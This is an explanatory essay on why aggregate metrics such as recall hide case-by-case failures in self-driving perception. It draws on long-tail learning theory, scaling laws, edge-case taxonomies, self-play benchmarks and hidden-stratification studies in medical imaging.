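# Average and Case-by-Case Reliability in Learned Perception and Driving Systems

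## Average performance and the single case

A self-driving car depends on software that uses camera images and other sensor readings to identify what is nearby, such as a cyclist ahead, a parked van or a child at the kerb. Engineers produce this software by machine learning, fitting it to many examples instead of writing out rules. They judge it by averages, such as the share of pedestrians it finds in a large collection of test images. These averages don't show which individual pedestrians the software will miss on the road. Two detectors can both find 99.9% of pedestrians even if one misses the other 0.1% more or less at random and the other misses one particular kind of pedestrian whenever that kind appears.

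An *instance* is one case the system must handle, such as a particular pedestrian at a particular crossing at a particular moment. An *aggregate metric* averages performance over many instances. *Instance-level reliability* is how dependably the system handles the same case when position, light, noise or timing changes slightly. Much of the argument over the safety of learned driving systems is about how far a good aggregate metric is evidence of good instance-level reliability.

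### From labelled images to a moving car

Most perception software is built with *supervised learning*. *Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a vision scientist who worked on autonomous cars, explains the method with buses. Developers collect a few hundred thousand images that contain a bus and a few hundred thousand similar ones that do not, and people label each image "bus" or "not bus". The developers set aside about 10% of the images and use the rest to train a deep neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The network produces an answer for each image, and the training procedure adjusts the values to lower the average error. Over many rounds, the network learns to associate the label "bus" with whatever the bus images have in common. The developers then use the images they set aside to check that the network also works on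 pictures outside the training set.

The accuracy of that check depends on the accuracy of the labels. The essay attributes wrong labels to inattentive human labellers and to ambiguous images, such as a drawing of a bus or a lone wheel that could belong to a bus or a delivery truck, and suggests 10% as a plausible share of wrong labels. Nobody can measure a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 against labels that are wrong far more often than that without rechecking the misses by hand.

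In the classical design that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes, a perception module uses data from cameras, radar and other sensors to detect and classify objects, mark out the drivable road, and estimate the position and speed of everything around the car. A prediction module forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. A planning module uses that forecast to choose a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module works from the output of the one before it, so if the perception module misses a pedestrian, the plan will omit her too, unless the system detects her with another sensor or in a later image.

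Many newer systems train these stages together, which engineers call end-to-end driving. One reason, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that developers may tune a separate perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. Joint training changes which average the developers minimise, but it is still an average over a collection of driving examples.

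### What an average leaves open

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the standard definitions. Each instance in a population has features $X$, which the system observes, and a true answer $Y$, which it must guess. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ turns features into a guess, and a *loss function* puts a number on how bad each guess is. The *risk*, or expected error, is the average loss over the whole distribution of cases:

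$$R = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(\hat{Y}(X), Y)]$$

With a loss of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. The law of iterated expectation, a basic rule of probability, allows anyone to take this average in two stages, first among cases with the same features and then across the different features:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(\hat{Y}(X), Y) \mid X]\,\big]$$

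The inner average is the failure probability for cases of one description. Suppose there are finitely many kinds of case, and that kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the total and fails with probability $\lambda_i$. Then

$$R = \sum_i p_i \lambda_i$$

The overall error is the average of the case-by-case failure probabilities, each weighted by how often that kind of case occurs. Many different sets of $\lambda_i$ give the same overall error. For example, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 could come from a system that fails at that rate on every kind of case, or from one that is perfect on 99% of cases and fails a tenth of the time on the other 1%.

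The textbook uses the two-stage formula to find the best possible predictor. If the predictor can take any form, one can minimise the inner average separately for every description, so the predictor with the best overall average is also the best on each kind of case. Real networks, however, have limited data and capacity, so they make some errors, and errors in rare cases add very little to the average. In one of the textbook's worked examples, a predictor could be wrong about every extreme value of its input and still have nearly optimal risk, because such values almost never occur. Driving has many kinds of situation that are each this rare but together common enough to matter, which engineers call the *long tail*. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020), a critique concerned mainly with predictions about people and societies, lists this among the drawbacks of probability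 models in general, because adopting one means giving the central tendency priority over the individual.

Engineers usually split a detector's error rate by type of error. A detector can find a real pedestrian (a true positive), miss one (a false negative), report a pedestrian who is not there (a false positive) or correctly report nothing (a true negative). *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real.

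If a detector examines 10,000 image patches, 1,000 of which contain a pedestrian, and reports 1,100 pedestrians, 990 of them real, its recall is 99%, its precision 90% and its accuracy 98.8%. If pedestrians become ten times rarer, 100 in 10,000, and the detector's rates of misses and false alarms stay the same, its recall remains 99%. Its precision falls to 45%, because there are far fewer real pedestrians relative to false alarms. A program that never reported a pedestrian would reach 99% accuracy on this second set with a recall of zero. Accuracy is therefore a poor score for detectors, and researchers tend to prefer summaries such as mean average precision, which combines precision and recall. All these scores are averages, and they partly reflect the mix of cases in the test.

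### Two detectors with one score

Suppose detector A misses each pedestrian with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of its other misses. Detector B misses every pedestrian in a yellow raincoat and detects everyone else, and 1 in 1,000 pedestrians wears a yellow raincoat. Pedestrians in yellow raincoats form a *subgroup*, a set of instances that share a property, whether or not anybody has labelled it. In the notation above, A has $\lambda_i = 0.001$ for every kind of pedestrian, while B has $\lambda_i = 1$ for those in yellow raincoats and 0 for everyone else.

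| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Expected misses among 1,000,000 pedestrians | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one miss in ten encounters with yellow raincoats | about 1% | 100% |
| Expected misses in those ten encounters | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chance of missing a random pedestrian on two looks in a row | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The 1% for detector A is $1 - 0.999^{10}$. The bottom row matters most for a moving car, whose cameras take many pictures of the same pedestrian as it approaches. A's misses are independent from one picture to the next, so its chance of missing somebody twice in a row is 0.001 × 0.001. If B misses somebody, it misses them again in the next picture because they are wearing the same raincoat. The chance of missing a random pedestrian twice is $\sum_i p_i \lambda_i^2$, which equals the square of the average miss rate plus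 the variance of the $\lambda_i$ across kinds of pedestrian. That variance is zero for A and almost the whole sum for B. The benefit of a second picture therefore depends on how unevenly the misses are spread across kinds of pedestrian, which recall does not measure. Real detectors lie somewhere between A and B, if only because two pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical.

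An ordinary test does not distinguish the two detectors. Suppose the developers draw 10,000 pedestrians at random, use one picture of each and record only whether the detector found the person. A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each pedestrian. B has the same chance, because 1 in 1,000 pedestrians wears a yellow raincoat. The number of misses therefore follows the same binomial distribution for both, with a mean of 10, and a larger test of the same design would not help. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, either detector has a 37% chance of a perfect score. The developers could tell A from B if they had clothing labels or several pictures of each person, or if someone looked through the misses and noticed the coats. Both detectors satisfy a guarantee of 99.9% recall over all pedestrians, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee, but B does not satisfy a conditional guarantee, which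 must hold for each kind of pedestrian.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give essentially the same puzzle about weather. In one world, the chance of rain is one half every day. In another, God picked half of the days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The records of wet and dry days look alike in both worlds, so a forecaster cannot tell from any number of them which world they live in.

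Their main result is more hopeful. Anyone who doubts a model can propose a rival, and if the two disagree about enough people, there is a large group for which they predict different averages. Data on that group will then refute at least one of them. In the detector example, an engineer who suspects that the detector misses people in yellow raincoats would predict a miss rate of 100% for that group, while the uniform model predicts 0.1%. A handful of photographs of people in yellow raincoats would show which prediction is wrong, but someone has to suspect raincoats before they can run this test.

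The guarantee also covers most of the population but not all of it. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% on whom two otherwise reconciled models still disagree. They propose extra deliberation or a panel of experts for the few people in his position. A subgroup of 1 in 1,000 could fall entirely within that 1%. More data can shrink the unresolved fraction, but a random sample of 10,000 pedestrians would include only about ten people in yellow raincoats.

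### What the reliability of one case can mean

A trained network is normally a fixed function that gives the same output for the same image every time, so its probability of failing on any one image is either 0 or 1. Detector A's random 1-in-1,000 misses must therefore come from variation in the image, such as the pedestrian being half a step further on, a cloud covering the sun, or the camera sensor adding different noise.

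Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make this precise. They write the overall failure rate of a classifier as

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\, \mathrm{Op}(x)\, dx$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The function $\mathrm{Op}(x)$, the *operational profile*, is the probability density of meeting $x$ in use, and all of the chance is in there. To assess a single case they restrict the integral to a small region around it. The result is the share of nearby inputs, weighted by how likely each one is, that the classifier gets wrong. If one cuts the whole input space into such regions, or cells, and adds up their failure rates with weights from the operational profile, the overall rate comes back. It is the sum $\sum_i p_i \lambda_i$ again, with cells as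 the kinds of case.

A cell's failure rate depends on its size and on how inputs are distributed inside it. Dong and colleagues keep each cell smaller than the shortest distance between two data points with different true labels, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label, and they assume that inputs are spread evenly within it. In their worked example, which classifies points in a unit square, that distance is about 0.004 and they use 250 × 250 cells. The classifier's average failure rate is 0.30% if every cell counts equally and 0.49% if the same cells are weighted by the operational profile.

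Cells that contain no data are harder to assess because they have no labels. The method treats the majority vote of the classifier's own outputs as the truth in these cells, which assumes that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. Detector B violates this assumption. In an unlabelled cell of yellow raincoats, it would output "no pedestrian" every time, and the method would rate the cell as perfectly reliable. The voting may partly explain why the classifier in the worked example got 1.8% of its test points wrong, well above either estimate. For photographs, the cells consist of small changes to pixel values. A pedestrian who turns her head or walks under a street lamp changes the pixels by much more, so variations that a human driver would consider trivial fall outside the cell.

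Deciding which cases count as alike is an old problem in probability theory. Roth and colleagues illustrate it with a life insurer that wants to know the probability that Alice will die within a year. The insurer cannot observe Alice's year repeatedly, so it looks up the death rate among people like her. But Alice belongs to many groups, by age, blood pressure, weight or job, and each group has its own rate. If the insurer narrows the group until everyone in it is just like Alice, there is nobody left to count. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and Hájek (2007), *The reference class problem is your problem too*, is a standard modern treatment. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, dates criticism of single-valued individual risks to 1866 and points out that valid medical methods can give the same patient very different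 risks. Stern argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members, and detectors A and B distribute the same 1 in 1,000 in two different ways.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability involves a choice of this sort. Somebody picks out a few features of the situation, ignores the rest and computes a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably looked up women with the same genetic mutation, and other doctors might have used other categories. On this account, *calibration* makes such numbers useful. Predictions are calibrated over a given set of cases if the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Calibrated forecasts give the number of events but not which ones will occur, so they are enough only for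 a person who cares equally about each event.

Suppose detector B is forecast to miss each pedestrian with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Over a million pedestrians, the forecast is calibrated, because about 1,000 misses are expected and about 1,000 occur. Over ten pedestrians in yellow raincoats, the same forecast gives 0.01 expected misses, but the detector misses all ten. The forecast might be good enough for an insurer who pays out on a fleet's total, but it should not satisfy a pedestrian who wears a yellow raincoat.

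In the life insurance example, Alice's year happens only once, but an engineer testing a driving system can stage the same crossing a hundred times, varying the pedestrian's position, the time of evening or the dirt on the lens, and count the misses. That count is a reasonable measure of instance-level reliability, provided that whoever reports it also states which variations were included. Detector B's reliability for a woman in a yellow raincoat is 0% if she wears the coat in every trial, but 99.9% if each trial also draws her clothes at random from what pedestrians wear.

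## Why rare situations are learned slowly

Training can produce a detector like B even if the developers make no mistakes, because a kind of case that makes up a share $p_i$ of the data adds at most $p_i$ to the average error rate. Detector B misses the 1 in 1,000 pedestrians who wear yellow raincoats, and learning to find them all would raise its recall by only 0.1 percentage points. A detector that misses 1% of ordinary pedestrians would gain as much by cutting that to 0.9%.

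Most developers train networks with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). At each step, the program draws a small batch of examples, computes a gradient that shows how to change every weight in the network to lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. About one in ten batches of 100 pedestrians includes someone in a yellow raincoat. A kind of pedestrian that makes up one in a million appears in about one batch in 10,000, and training on the other batches adjusts the weights to fit other pedestrians. Training losses usually penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, so a badly misjudged case changes the weights more when it does appear, but this does not make it appear more often.

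### Signal and noise

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that rare cases are harder to learn than their low frequency alone would suggest. They warn against relying on ever more data for end-to-end imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human driving. The essay appears on the website of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and ends with a link to the company's own way around the problem. Mobileye therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the derivation is short enough to check.

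Their toy model has one common type of input, which makes up 90% of the training examples. This input has two correct labels, and a coin toss decides which one the data records. A driving equivalent would be an obstacle that a car can pass on either side, where the log records only the side one driver chose. Many rare inputs share the other 10%, and each has a single correct label. The network has one hidden layer and trains on one example at a time. The input has $d$ dimensions.

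A rare input with frequency $p$ appears about $pT$ times in $T$ training steps. Each time, it pushes the weights in the direction they must move for the network to learn it, so the signal grows as $pT$.

The common input appears at almost every step. The network may already have learned that its two labels are equally likely, but each recorded label is one or the other, so each example still pushes the weights. These pushes cancel on average, but their sum drifts like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push lies along the direction that matters for the rare input, which gives noise of about $\sqrt{T/d}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

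$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}$$

The network can learn the rare input reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which takes

$$T \approx \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

steps. A case that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times more. With $d = 1{,}000$ and constant factors left out, the formula gives these numbers:

| Frequency of the case | Training steps needed | Times the case has appeared by then |
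|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 |

A case ten times rarer needs more than ten times as many steps, because ten appearances are no longer enough to learn it. A longer run accumulates more noise, so the network must see the rarer case more often, as the last column shows.

The result depends on common examples continually disturbing the weights that the rare case needs. In the ideal network that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, this would not happen, because each group of rare inputs has its own hidden neuron, a ReLU. Common inputs leave that neuron off, so they do not update it. The noise should therefore fade as training approaches that solution, but the essay does not show how soon.

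The toy model also assigns the rare labels arbitrarily, so nothing the network learns about one rare input can help it with the next. But real rare cases overlap with common ones, since a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat still has legs and walks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua overstate the limits by calling them information-theoretic. A program that stored every example could return a rare input's label after one occurrence, so the obstacle in their model comes from SGD, not from a lack of information in the data.

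### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, make a related argument without assuming a particular network. They divide the training data into ordinary and safety-critical examples, and suppose that the gradients of the ordinary ones average to zero. An engineer can then estimate the overall gradient by averaging over all examples, with the ordinary examples' gradients either included or set to zero. Both estimates are correct on average. But if individual gradients are about equally large in the two groups, the first estimate has at least $1/p$ times the variance of the second, where $p$ is the share of critical examples. For events that make up one example in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. Liu and Feng describe this factor of $1/p$ as exponential growth with rarity because they define rarity as $-\log_{10} p$.

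The square in the Mobileye formula also follows from these assumptions. Suppose single gradients have typical size $s$ and critical examples have a mean gradient of size $m$. The critical examples then contribute a signal of $pm$ to the overall average, while the noise after $n$ examples is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so the signal stands out only when $n$ reaches about $s^2/(m^2p^2)$. If the engineer removes the ordinary examples' contributions, the noise falls to $s\sqrt{p/n}$ and $n$ need only reach about $s^2/(m^2p)$. A perfect filter for critical examples would therefore reduce the required $n$ by a factor of $1/p$.

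In supervised training, Liu and Feng's two assumptions tend to hold at different times. Gradients are most similar in size at the start, when the weights are random, but the gradients from ordinary examples lose their shared direction only after the network has learned those examples. Liu and Feng say they make both assumptions to simplify the analysis, so the factor of a million is a rough indication of scale.

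They add that the problem grows as a driving system improves, because a safer car produces fewer safety-critical events to learn from. Methods that rebalance training data between common and rare classes usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, but the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1.

A filter also needs a definition of a critical example, which must cover more than crashes. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the training data must include near misses, because the network needs examples of both success and failure to learn how to avoid a crash. Much of a crash recording may also be uninformative, since the danger may arise only in the last few seconds. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that rare and complex cases are hard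 to pick out without missing many or raising many false alarms. Detector B would be little help in finding its own critical examples, because it reports nothing when shown a yellow raincoat.

### From one rare case to the long tail

To get from one rare case to the whole error rate, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua need to know how many rare cases there are. They assume a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail, with more of the total in rare kinds. Suppose the network has learned all the kinds more common than the $i$-th and fails on the rest. Its error is the combined frequency of the rest:

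$$\epsilon = \sum_{j \ge i} p_j \propto i^{1-\beta}$$

Solving for $i$ gives $i \propto \epsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)}$, and so the rarest kind that the network has to master has frequency $p_i \propto \epsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. With this frequency, the formula for a single case becomes

$$T \propto \frac{1}{d\,\epsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}$$

For $\beta = 2$ the exponent is 4, so the error falls as $T^{-1/4}$ and halving it takes 16 times as much training. For $\beta = 1.25$ the exponent is $2.5/0.25 = 10$, so the error falls as $T^{-1/10}$ and halving it takes 1,024 times as much training.

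SGD noise accounts for only half of each exponent. A learner that needed to see each kind of situation once would require about $1/p_i$ examples, and its error would fall as $T^{-1/2}$ for $\beta = 2$ and $T^{-1/5}$ for $\beta = 1.25$. Even this learner would need 32 times the data to halve its error in the heavier tail ($\beta = 1.25$), so a better training algorithm would not remove the whole problem.

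As evidence that real systems improve this slowly, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models. They say that it has error falling as a power of the number of examples with an exponent below 0.1, so that a hundredfold reduction would take about $10^{20}$ times more data. The original paper reports a much larger exponent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

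$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of adjustable weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. $E$ is a floor that no amount of data or model size can remove. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the unrounded exponents in the paper's source files, 0.3392 for model size and 0.2849 for data. They also refitted the formula to 240 data points that they reconstructed from a published figure, and obtained 0.3478 and 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their own fitting program had stopped too early. With a data exponent of 0.2849, a hundredfold reduction takes about $10^7$ times more data, and with 0.3658 about 300,000 times more.

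Those exponents apply only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. Under the refitted formula, an increase from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens cuts that part by 57%, but for a very large model the total loss falls by only about 6%, from 2.01 to 1.90. Fitting a power law to the total loss, with no floor, therefore gives much smaller exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists a law in which loss falls as $N^{-0.095}$ when data grows in proportion to model size, so the exponent for data is also 0.095. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua may have had a figure like this in mind, but it does not come from the Chinchilla law, and a curve fitted without a floor is unreliable for predicting a hundredfold improvement.

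In the toy model's formula, the Chinchilla data exponent of 0.2849 would correspond to a tail exponent of about 2.3, a lighter tail than in either of the essay's examples. Long extrapolations are also doubtful. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts held-out losses less accurately as the gap in computing power widens between the models used to fit it and the models it predicts. All of these figures concern average losses on text, so we cannot tell from them how heavy the tail is on the road.

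### Kinds of edge case

Engineers call unusual driving situations *edge cases*. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes two ways these situations can be missing from training data. Some fall between clusters of examples. A car trained on dry and wet roads, for instance, may arbitrarily treat a damp road without puddles as one or the other. Others lie far outside every cluster, such as a frozen or flooded road for a car trained on neither. Engineers usually respond to both by collecting the missing data.

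A situation can also be part of normal driving but too rare to appear in the data collected so far. For example, a dry road is occasionally slippery because somebody has spilled oil or sand. Koopman compares this to learning the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a million tickets. The sample will probably include no prize of $1 million or more, even though people buy tickets to win those prizes.

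In other cases all the parts are familiar and only the combination is new. When a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross if they mean to, and drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of elements. A hundred elements can form 161,700 different groups of three.

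Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common on the street. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained in rain or in construction zones. He also says that any mistake by a car without an equipment fault is, by definition, the result of an edge case. Defining edge cases this way makes the claim impossible to test, and it leaves out networks that fail on well-represented cases for other reasons, such as limited capacity.

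Koopman's main argument is that fixing individual edge cases makes little difference when there are very many kinds, each very rare. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar hazard once every 1,000 miles. If there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, each occurring once in a million miles, engineers who fix 100 kinds remove a tenth of the problem. If there are a million kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles, the same 100 fixes remove one ten-thousandth of it. Koopman believes that driving resembles the second situation, and that developers are "easily a decade away" from catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, if they ever can. In the meantime, companies rely on remote human staff to handle some of the remaining cases. He does not measure how much of the risk comes from very rare hazards.

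Liu and Feng, by contrast, argue that a single kind of event is hard to learn if it is rare enough and its surroundings vary enough, so the shape of the distribution is not essential. The two views are compatible because, in the Mobileye derivation, a case's rarity determines how long the network takes to learn it, and the shape of the tail determines how many such cases remain.

### Estimating what is still unseen

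A statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how much of the tail is still missing from a set of observations. Count the types that have appeared exactly once, $N_1$, and divide by the total number of observations, $n$. The result is an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a type that has not appeared before:

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

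Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual encounters and its engineers sort them into kinds, 300 of which occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is 300/10,000, or 3%. If the fleet has 2,000 unusual encounters a week, about 60 of next week's will be of kinds that aren't yet in the log.

The method works even when the number of unseen types is unknown, because a type with probability $p$ appears exactly once in $n$ independent observations with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is the expected combined probability of the types that have not appeared after $n-1$ observations.

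The estimated 3% would fall slowly as the log grew. In a Zipf tail with $\beta = 2$, ten times as many encounters would cut it to about 0.9%, and with $\beta = 1.25$ only to about 1.9%. A company could therefore measure how heavy its own tail is by repeating the calculation as its log grows.

The calculation assumes that new encounters come from the same mix as the old ones, so a move to a snowy city would invalidate it. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort encounters into kinds. If they treat every encounter as its own kind, the estimate is 100%, which is a form of the reference class problem. The log also omits encounters the car never noticed. The 3% estimates only how often new kinds appear and doesn't measure how dangerous they are.

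### More data, self-play and simulation

Driving systems improve with more data and larger models. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 for the claim that this improvement is predictable. Under the Mobileye argument, improvement would also be smooth, but slow. A better average therefore doesn't show whether rare situations are learned slowly unless there are separate results for rare or difficult situations.

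Rowe and colleagues provide such results for *self-play*, in which copies of the same network control all the cars in a simulation and learn from meeting one another. They first train a small teacher network that receives the exact position of everything in the scene. A larger, camera-based network then learns to imitate the teacher in whatever situations it gets itself into. Finally, they adapt its perception to real images. They tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, against the same design trained to copy human driving. They also tested a version of the human-trained network with added synthetic data from a system called SimScale. Higher scores are better:

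| Difficulty | Copies human driving | Copies human driving, plus synthetic data | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 25.8 | 21.6 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.1 | 38.5 |

Self-play raised the average by 2.8 points but lowered the score on the extreme scenarios by 10.9. Nearly all the gain came from the medium scenarios. The synthetic data also raised the average but lowered scores on both the hard and extreme scenarios.

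Rowe and colleagues attribute the drop to driving style. Other cars in the extreme scenarios try to cause a collision. The human-trained network tends to drive fast and happens to outrun them, while the self-play network yields and often gets stuck. Across all four levels of the test, the human-trained network collided at an average of 5.27 metres per second and the self-play network at 1.95. Because these averages are not specific to the extreme level, they support the explanation only indirectly.

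On a second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, self-play raised the score from 59.4 to 63.5 when the test began with the car in a displaced position, such as too near the edge of the road. It lowered the score from 80.9 to 77.8 when the car began in an ordinary position. The synthetic data improved both scores, to 64.6 and 84.2.

In the training simulator, a network that only copied its teacher's driving stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while self-play continued to help. This fits Mobileye's warning about imitation, but Rowe and colleagues explain it differently. They say a network that only copies good driving never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Their simulator represents cars, pedestrians and cyclists as plain boxes and leaves out debris, weather and lighting, so self-play in it can produce rare interactions between cars but not rare appearances, such as a yellow raincoat.

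*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training a driving network to cope with simulated road users that are learning to make it fail. The results are averages over six learning algorithms. Compared with training on replayed traffic, the method cut the crash rate in ordinary replayed scenarios from 20.9% to 15.9%. Against the adversary from its own training, the rate fell from 37.4% to 28.9%, and against three other kinds of adversary it fell by 22% to 30%. In dangerous or unusual scenarios taken from real driving logs, near misses fell from 90% to 63% when the surrounding traffic could react.

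Performance in rare and ordinary situations improved by similar proportions in this experiment, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the Mobileye argument. But a network that crashes in 16% of ordinary scenarios is still learning common skills and has not reached the stage where only one-in-a-million events are left to learn. The researchers also say that extending the method to camera images remains difficult.

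Developers can speed up the learning of a rare case they already know about by training on more examples of it. If they raise its share of the training examples from one in a million to one in a thousand, the number of steps in the Mobileye formula falls by a factor of a million. They still have to find the examples, and collecting 1,000 examples of a one-in-a-million case takes about a billion observations. A filter can search those observations so that the system doesn't have to train on all of them. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which looks for moments when the human driver and the automated system would act differently, but they found no published details. Methods that train for the worst-performing group also give rare cases more weight, if someone can define the groups. Much of the research on rare cases has safety testing as a goal. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues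 (2025) reviewed 110 studies in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, and 80 of them listed it.

People learn to drive from far less data. Liu and Feng note that a human typically needs under 100 hours, and they suggest that models with better general reasoning might need fewer examples of each rare event. Their main candidates are large vision-language models, which train on text and images from far beyond driving but sometimes describe things that are not there. This approach would avoid the need to learn every rare case separately, which Mobileye's toy model assumes.

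Even a known problem with plenty of examples may be hard to fix by retraining. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes it hard to work out which new data would correct a faulty behavior, though he calls this speculation.

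## How hidden subgroups and shortcuts make a detector brittle

A network can also do badly on a common kind of case. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained a network to sort X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with surgical hardware such as screws, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal images and degenerative disease in 43%. Worn joints are often harder to see in an X-ray than metal. The labels were also poor, since only 60% of the images in which a radiologist found degenerative disease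 were labeled abnormal.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem *hidden stratification*. One label covers several kinds of case that look different, and the developers have no record of which cases belong to which kind, so a good overall score can hide a poor score on one kind. For example, a network for finding hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test. It found only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist described as subtle. Both differences were statistically significant, although the second is based on about four missed fractures.

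Their most worrying example concerns collapsed lungs. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. The network had an AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 90% for cases with a drain, but 0.77 and 60% for those without. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. The overall AUC was 0.87. If both groups had been compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would have been the weighted average of the two, about 0.91, so the comparisons probably used different images.

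Finding the drains took an expert who recognised what the errors had in common. Developers can instead list the subgroups in advance and label the test data to match, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did for the hip fractures, but they find only the problems they have thought of. The team also tried k-means clustering, which groups images that produce similar signals inside the network. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the cluster with many errors and 84% of the cluster with few. The method hardly worked on the limb X-rays, where hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

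*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering in general can miss a subgroup, because a network learns in training to ignore details that don't help it predict the label, and its internal signals may no longer contain the detail that defines the subgroup. Developers can also flag images that lie far from the training data, but this tends to catch gross outliers and miss subtle differences in how a machine took the picture.

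Splitting test results by recorded attributes reveals a performance gap only if the records include the relevant attribute. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the miss rate for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but by only 3 points between men and women. Developers who compared only the sexes would have missed the gap between age groups.

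Road datasets have the same weakness if they label people as "pedestrian" and record nothing about their clothes. Koopman, whose team found a perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow, says that a system trained on data without yellow raincoats may learn to classify anything yellow as a road sign. An article from Ansys, which sells simulation software, describes a system that correctly identified pedestrians along a city street and then missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest. Both accounts show that the failure occurs, but neither gives a miss rate.

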